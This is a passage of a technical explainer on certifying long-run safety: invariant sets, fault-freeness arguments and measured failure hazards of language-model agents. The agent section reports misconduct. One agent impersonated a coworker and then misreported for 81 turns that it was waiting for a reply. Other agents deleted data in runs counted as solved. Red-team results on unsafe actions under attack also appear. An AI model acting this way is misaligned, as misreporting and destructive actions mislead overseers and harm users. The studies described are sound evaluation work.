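- The safe set is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge.
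- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution.
- The possible disturbances form a known compact set $D$, and the distribution has full support on it: any region around any point of $D$, however small, has a positive probability.

A *robust invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave under any disturbance in $D$. Under these assumptions, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some initial state if and only if the safe set contains a nonempty robust invariant set.

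One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in such a set never leaves it. For the other direction, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$, and suppose it is positive somewhere:

1. The probability of surviving $T$ steps can drop suddenly as the starting state changes, but it cannot be much higher just beside a state than at the state itself. $V$ inherits this property as $T$ grows, and any function with this property has a highest value on a compact set. Call that value $M$.
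2. Let $S$ be the set of states where $V = M$. From a state in $S$, the average of $V$ at the next state is also $M$. No state has a higher value, so the next state is in $S$ with probability 1.
3. The system therefore stays in $S$ forever with probability 1, which means that $M$ = 1.
4. Suppose some disturbance in $D$ could take the system out of $S$. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do so too, and by full support they have a positive probability. That contradicts step 2, so $S$ is a robust invariant set.

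The system therefore has either a 100% or a 0% chance of staying safe forever from the best starting state. Other starting states can have a chance in between, because the system may or may not reach a state from which it is certain to stay safe.

Wu and his co-authors credit Tkachev and Abate with an earlier result about sets that a system leaves with probability zero. Under the full-support assumption, the result also applies to sets that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. This is useful because engineers can look for such a set without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

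### Bounded noise and its failure rate

Now suppose that $w$ in the example never exceeds 0.5 in size. From any state between −1 and 1, the term $0.5\,x$ is also at most 0.5 in size, so the next state is again between −1 and 1. The interval is a robust invariant set, and a system that starts in it stays safe forever.

This conclusion depends on the exact limit on $w$. If $w can be as large as 0.51, six consecutive pushes near that size take the system from the centre past 1. The interval then contains no robust invariant set, so by the theorem the system is certain to leave it eventually from every starting state. An engineer who underestimated the largest push by 2% would claim permanent safety for a system that is bound to fail, though possibly only after a very long time.

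If $w$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, $|w|$ exceeds the assumed bound of 0.5 with probability about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. At ten steps per second, the chance that this happens at least once is about 2% in the first hour and reaches 50% after about 34 hours. Risk still accumulates over the run, but it is now the risk that the assumption behind the safety claim fails.

A push of more than 0.5 seldom causes a violation, because the state must already be far from the centre. Over a million steps, the assumption that no push exceeds 0.5 fails with probability 44%, while the best exponential certificate above limits the risk of a violation to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. For independent Gaussian noise, the certificate is therefore a much stronger argument for safety than the assumption.

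The invariance argument has a different advantage in that it does not require independence. In the earlier example where the controller's measurement of $x$ is off by $e$, the state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t - 0.5\,e_t + w_t$. If $e$ never exceeds 0.2 in size and $w$ never exceeds 0.4, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 in size. This holds for any pattern of errors and pushes within those limits. However, allowing for measurement error lowers the limit on $w$ from 0.5 to 0.4, which Gaussian noise would exceed about 110 times as often.

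Some limits are credible because they are physical, such as a motor's maximum torque. A perception network's error has no such limit, apart from the range of values the network can output. If engineers estimate a limit from test data, the error has some chance of exceeding it at each step, and in fog it may do so many times in a row.

### Certifying that a system reaches the invariant set

Wu and his co-authors turn their theorem into a two-stage method for systems where the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances are known but the distribution of those disturbances is not.

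The first stage needs no data. A computer searches for a function $v$ that is negative at every unsafe state the system could reach in one step. The next value of $v$ must also be at least $\gamma$ times the current one, from every safe state and under every disturbance in $D$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $v \ge 0$ now, then $v \ge 0$ at the next step too, so the states where $v \ge 0$ form a robust invariant set.

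The second stage uses sampled disturbances to certify that the system reaches this set safely. The computer looks for another function $h$ that is zero or negative at unsafe states. Outside the invariant set, $h$ must grow by at least a factor $\gamma$, now above 1, under every sampled disturbance. Since $h$ is at most some number $H$ there, it can't keep growing. A system that starts with $h \ge \beta$ and grows at this rate must reach the invariant set within

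$$K = \lfloor \log_\gamma (H/\beta) \rfloor + 1$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down.

With confidence $1-\delta$ over the samples, the growth condition holds at the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ from every certified state outside the invariant set. This takes at least $\frac{2}{\epsilon}(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + n)$ samples, where $n$ is the number of coefficients the computer can adjust. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, with one extra coefficient that the software requires, $\epsilon$ = 3% and 99.9% confidence take about 1,530 samples. By the chain rule, the probability of staying safe forever is then at least

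$$(1-\epsilon)^K.$$

The exponent counts only the steps needed to reach the invariant set, so the guarantee does not weaken as the run gets longer.

In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1. At each step, the distance $r$ from the centre is multiplied by at most $0.9 + r^2$, so a system inside the smaller disc where $r^2 \le 0.1$ can't leave it. That disc covers 10% of the safe set. From a starting distance of 0.45, the method guarantees a 94% chance of staying safe forever. The same group's method for runs of limited length guarantees only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, over 100 steps.

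Even 94% is an underestimate. From that starting point, the system enters the smaller disc at the first step unless the disturbance is nearly five standard deviations above its mean, so the true chance is above 99.999%.

The table shows how much of the safe set different methods certified in three of the nine test systems. The worst-case method requires $h$ to grow under every possible disturbance.

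| System | Invariant set alone | Worst-case method | At least 80% chance of lasting safety | At least 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 10.0% | 10.0% | 42.8% | 74.2% |
| Predator and prey | 66.9% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Six state variables | 6.5% | 6.5% | 19.1% | 72.5% |

The method also works with a poor invariant set. In the predator-prey model, starting from an invariant set that covered 11.6% of the safe set led to a certified region of 89.1%, compared with 93.7% when starting from a larger one.

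All these guarantees depend on the limits of $D$. The predator-prey model uses noise from a heavy-tailed distribution, cut off at 0.5 in either direction. If real noise followed the same distribution without the cut-off, it would pass 0.5 about once in 70,000 steps, or about every two hours at ten steps per second.

An engineer can also bound the probability that a system stays safe indefinitely without finding an invariant set. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compute lower and upper bounds on this probability in *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. They point out that an invariant set can be hard to compute even when one exists. If the upper bound is close to zero, the engineer has reason to stop looking for a permanent guarantee.

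### The chance that a system has no faults

Reliability researchers have a different argument for lasting safety, based on uncertainty about the design rather than randomness in the run. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider software that may contain a fault that could make it violate a safety requirement. Without such a fault, it will never fail in this way. So if the probability that it has no such fault is $P_0$, the probability that it operates safely for any length of time is at least $P_0$.

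Suppose a system must handle 10,000 independent demands with at least a 90% chance of no failure. Engineers could show that the probability of failure is at most about 10⁻⁵ per demand, or they could show that the software is free of faults with probability 90%. If they showed the second, the 90% chance of no failure would also hold for a million demands.

Survival levels off because it is an average over good and bad cases, as with trips in clear weather and fog. But every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a 90% floor means a 10% chance that all of them have the fault. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that such a floor may not be enough by itself. If faulty aircraft software failed on 1% of flights, a 10% chance of having it would probably be unacceptable.

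Operation without failures raises confidence above the floor of $P_0$. To avoid guessing how often faulty software would fail, the prediction assumes the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic result. This rate can't be very high, because the software would probably have failed already, or very low, because future failures would then be unlikely. If $P_0$ is 50% and a fleet has operated for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is at least 83%. As the future period gets longer, the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure falls back towards 50%.

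*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this to growing fleets of autonomous vehicles. With $P_0$ = 92%, past safe operation supports 95% confidence in the safety of about five times as much future operation. A fleet of constant size could therefore run for about five years after one year of safe operation. A fleet that grows at a constant rate would reach the same amount of operation in about a year and a half.

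*Test-centric safety assurance*, a 2022 talk on autonomous vehicles, is much more sceptical. It concludes that "probably perfect" arguments and gradual deployment won't work as people hope, and that safety testing without a driver is unsafe. If the software has a fault, other road users may be the ones who discover it. The link between good development practice and $P_0$ also needs evidence, and Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory by experiment.

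It is hard to defend a claim that a large perception network has no faults. Bishop and his co-authors consider a zero failure probability generally implausible for complex control functions that depend on machine learning. They find it more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting like a mine or a factory. Such a monitor might brake when a laser scanner detects a fixed obstacle too close ahead. The network could then make mistakes without making the vehicle unsafe, provided the monitor catches every dangerous one.

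A small network that receives a few measurements instead of images is another candidate, because verification software can sometimes prove that its output is acceptable for every input in a given range. The proof would still have to cover the right range and the right requirement. Experience with earlier products is weaker evidence for a learned component, since retraining creates a new product whose faults may differ.

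A more modest claim is that the failure probability is very probably below some small $q$. If it is below $q$ with probability $P_1$, the probability of surviving $T$ demands is at least $P_1(1-q)^T$. Bishop and his co-authors suggest that verification, simulation, track tests and results from similar systems could support such a claim. With 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, the guaranteed chance of no accident is about 79% over a million kilometres but only 29% over 100 million, so the guarantee again weakens with distance.

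### Repair, resets and safe stopping

Repair can limit the number of violations without preventing the first one. Suppose a system has 20 defects, and after each accident engineers have a 50% chance of removing the defect that caused it. Each defect then causes at most two accidents on average, so the expected total is at most 40, however long the system operates. Bishop and colleagues warn that this reasoning may fail for machine learning, because attempted repairs may move the failure rate up and down instead of steadily reducing it.

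Improvements made before any violation can leave a positive chance that none ever occurs, but only if the risk per step keeps shrinking fast enough, as it does when the hazard halves at every step.

A reset returns the system to a good state, for example by recalibrating a camera every night. This stops errors from building up, but the risk still accumulates over many days. A reset makes lasting safety possible only if it always works in time. If the walking robot could steady itself after every stumble, it would never fall. If it fell after one stumble in a thousand and otherwise recovered at once, it would fall about once in 100,000 steps.

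Stopping safely ends the exposure. A car parked off the road is in something close to an invariant set, so an engineer can treat pulling over as the second stage of the method above. If pulling over takes ten seconds, or 100 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about 10⁻⁵ for a 99.9% chance of doing it safely. Achieving that $\epsilon$ would take about 4.6 million samples, even for the two-variable polynomial.

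The car must also recognise when to stop. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design in which a monitor checks the main system's commands and can switch to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state. It shows that conclusions drawn from failure logs can be dangerously optimistic if the logs don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. False alarms are hard to identify because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

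An ordinary trip also ends in a safe stop. If a car parks with probability $s$ at each step and has a violation with probability $p$, the chance that it parks before any violation is

$$\frac{s}{s+p}.$$

If trips last an hour on average and the hazard is one in a million per step, the car has about a 96.5% chance of completing a trip without a violation. But it starts another trip the next day, and its chance of completing 100 trips without a violation is about 3%.

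## Measured failure rates of language-model agents over long runs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result before choosing the next. Each action is a step, and some runs contain hundreds of steps, so researchers can use agents to test whether the hazard is constant in practice.

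Most of the data concern failure to complete a task, not safety violations. In 92 of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the agent never acted on a shared or outside system, so the only result was a wrong or missing answer. An agent can also do harm while completing its task. Wang and colleagues cite runs that counted as solved even though the agent had deleted data.

### A half-life for agents

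METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

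$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He judged that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has an extra parameter, but he did not compare them formally.

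Human success rates fell much more slowly. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour ones, where a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, when his own model squares it.)

METR's data can't show directly how risk builds up during a run, because they compare success on different tasks, and the longer tasks may also be harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post responding to Ord's model, treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is $h/(h+t)$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, a ratio that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly better than the half-life model's does.

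In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his view. New fits used a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

which has a constant hazard if $k = 1$, a falling one if $k$ is lower and a rising one if it is higher. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

The choice of curve matters most when the required success rate is high. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds if the hazard is constant and about 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

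### Why a mixture of tasks looks like a falling hazard

Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk. Overall success is 63% on ten-minute tasks and 27% on hour-long ones. The hazard implied by the curve of success against task length falls from 5.5% in the first minute to only about 1% after an hour, even though no task's own hazard changes, because almost all the hour-long tasks that agents complete are the easier kind. The same thing happened with the fleet of cars in clear weather and fog.

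Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced METR's fitted curve exactly whenever the curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Tasks with rising hazards could also have produced it. A Weibull fit with $k$ below 1 therefore doesn't show that the hazard falls during a task.

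*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o on simulated retail tasks. The model succeeded 61% of the time on a single try, but its chance of succeeding on all eight tries at a task was 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance and the tries were independent, the chance of eight successes would be only 2%, so some tasks must be much easier for the model than others.

Zhao uses pairs of runs to test whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant, two successful runs of a 30-minute task are exactly as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult 60-minute task, since both require an hour's work without a failure. This also holds on average across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, pairs succeed as often as single runs on tasks more than twice as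 long, and if it rises, the matching tasks are less than twice as long.

In METR's data, the matching tasks were typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long for the strongest models, which points to a rising hazard. None of Zhao's main tests found clear evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao also compared runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share errors. These comparisons ruled out a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models in an older data release, including o3 and GPT-5, and for three of five in a newer one.

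The evidence for a rising hazard is still weak. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release that METR had timed people doing, the result was inconclusive for all ten of the strongest models. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent, the data would suggest a rising hazard even if the hazard stayed constant during each run.

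### Human minutes and agent steps

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. The table shows success rates with their standard agent program.

| Human time | Mean of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
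| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

They conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, but for Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3 it falls more slowly when task length is measured by how long the tasks take humans. For Qwen3 30B, they raise the success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power, which gives 33%, and compare this with the measured 22.2% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The fourth power assumes that these tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones. They are at least six times as long, which lowers the prediction to 19% or less. For DeepSeek V3, the longest tasks are at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so the prediction is at most 17%, compared with the measured 79.8%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain much of this difference.

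The time a task takes a person is also a poor predictor of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. The average score, which includes partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

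Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposedly fast decline to errors that persist from one step to the next. But if any error ruins a task, persistence makes error-free runs more likely for a given average error rate, as it did for the obstacle detector. Persistence would lower the success rate only if agents could recover from brief errors but not from long strings of them.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions that would complete it, rather than by the steps an agent takes, because a struggling agent takes more steps. In more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate as this minimum rose.

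*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks with a known number of required steps, such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain of links. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve, which assumes a constant failure rate per step, fitted the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden drop. On the chain task, however, some models failed much more abruptly. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains but only 13% of sixteen-step chains, whereas a constant failure rate per step would give about 75%. Most of the models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

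Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises within a run, but the drop doesn't establish this. Agents rarely recover from an error, Mittal finds, so steps after the first error tend to be wrong too. The share of correct steps would therefore fall even if the chance of a first error at each step stayed constant.

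The projections to longer tasks are also puzzling. Mittal gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The gap may arise because the projection averages separate curves for different models and tasks, and the most reliable ones keep the average up.

In the study, giving agents a shortened history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Presenting all the operations in a single prompt left the rate of decline about the same. Both results suggest that the number of dependent steps matters more than the amount of text the model has to process.

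### Errors that contaminate a run

An agent's error can remain in its notes or plans for a long time before it causes a failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

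They model this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. In a contaminated run, the agent detects and repairs the error with probability $r$, which returns the run to clean, or the run fails with probability $b$. Failure is permanent. A run can fail only after contamination, just as the walking robot fell only after a stumble, so the hazard again starts at zero and rises before levelling off.

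Once a run is contaminated, it eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails before recovering is $b/(r+b)$. The mean number of steps before failure, starting clean, is

$$\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{b}\left(1+\frac{r}{q}\right).$$

With their illustrative values of $q$ = 3% and $b$ = 5%, the recovery rate has a large effect:

| Recovery rate per step | Contaminations that end in failure | Chance of no failure in 100 steps | Mean steps before failure |
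|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 53 |
| 10% | 33% | 44% | 120 |
| 25% | 17% | 64% | 220 |
| 50% | 9% | 77% | 387 |

Without recovery, every error eventually causes failure, and halving the error rate raises mean survival only from 53 steps to 87. At the original error rate, a 25% recovery rate raises it to 220 steps because most errors no longer lead to failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival in this model depends mainly on recovery. But once agents recover reasonably often, preventing errors helps just as much. Starting from a 25% recovery rate, halving the error rate raises mean survival to 420 steps, a slightly larger gain than from doubling the recovery rate.

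Agents missed many chances to recover in the annotated runs. In 68 of the 95, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the false belief behind the old one.

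These figures can't provide a recovery rate because the sample contains only failed runs, which excludes any agent that repaired its error and finished the task. Wang and colleagues also did not have people repeat the annotation to check the language model's work. They cite an experiment that gives better evidence that errors lead to more errors. Researchers inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, and its accuracy on later steps fell.

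Some failures originate outside the agent's reasoning. In one part of a public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Counting these runs as agent errors would distort any estimate of the hazard.

### Certifying every stage of an agent

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tried to guarantee a whole run with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to choose a set of plausible answers. The agent classified network traffic in one stage and identified the type of attack in the next. By the union bound, if each stage's set misses the right answer at most 5% of the time, the chance that either set misses is at most 10%.

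Across 12 combinations of models, datasets and tasks, both sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of cases on average. Misses at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.30, since some cases were hard for both. With that correlation and a 5% miss rate at each stage, the formula used earlier for two detectors gives 91.7%, which is close to the measured average.

Li did not test longer chains. A 20-stage agent with the same overall target could allow each stage a miss rate of only 0.5%, and calibrating each stage to that rate would need at least 199 labelled examples. A bigger obstacle is that most agents choose each action as they go, so they have no fixed list of stages to calibrate.

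The guarantee also failed completely when the data changed. Li applied classifiers calibrated on one dataset to traffic from the other, and the prediction sets missed the right answer every time, even where the classifier's top answer was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, which at least gives an operator a visible warning.

### Unsafe actions by run length

Few studies measure how often agents behave unsafely at different run lengths. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests agents against an automated attacker that adapts to their responses, and a language model judges whether each episode was unsafe. Raising the limit on turns from four to ten increased the share of unsafe episodes from 43.3% to 49.4%. The share rose from 62.9% to 80.0% in a category of failures that build up over several steps, and from 30.9% to 35.5% in the other 14 categories combined.

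If every episode had the same constant risk per turn and used all its turns, a 43.3% risk over four turns would rise to about 76% over ten. The measured increase is much smaller, but this may be because some agents resist certain attacks however long the attacks continue, while others fail almost at once. Some episodes may also end before the turn limit. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that agents become safer during a run. The rates also describe agents under attack, so they can't be converted into a risk per hour of ordinary use.

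*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in more than 2,500 runs averaging 14.7 turns, and found that some safety failures appeared only after several safe steps. A test that stopped after those steps would have counted the runs as safe. To estimate the hazard of unsafe actions, researchers would need to record the turn at which each run first became unsafe and how many runs were still safe and going at that point.
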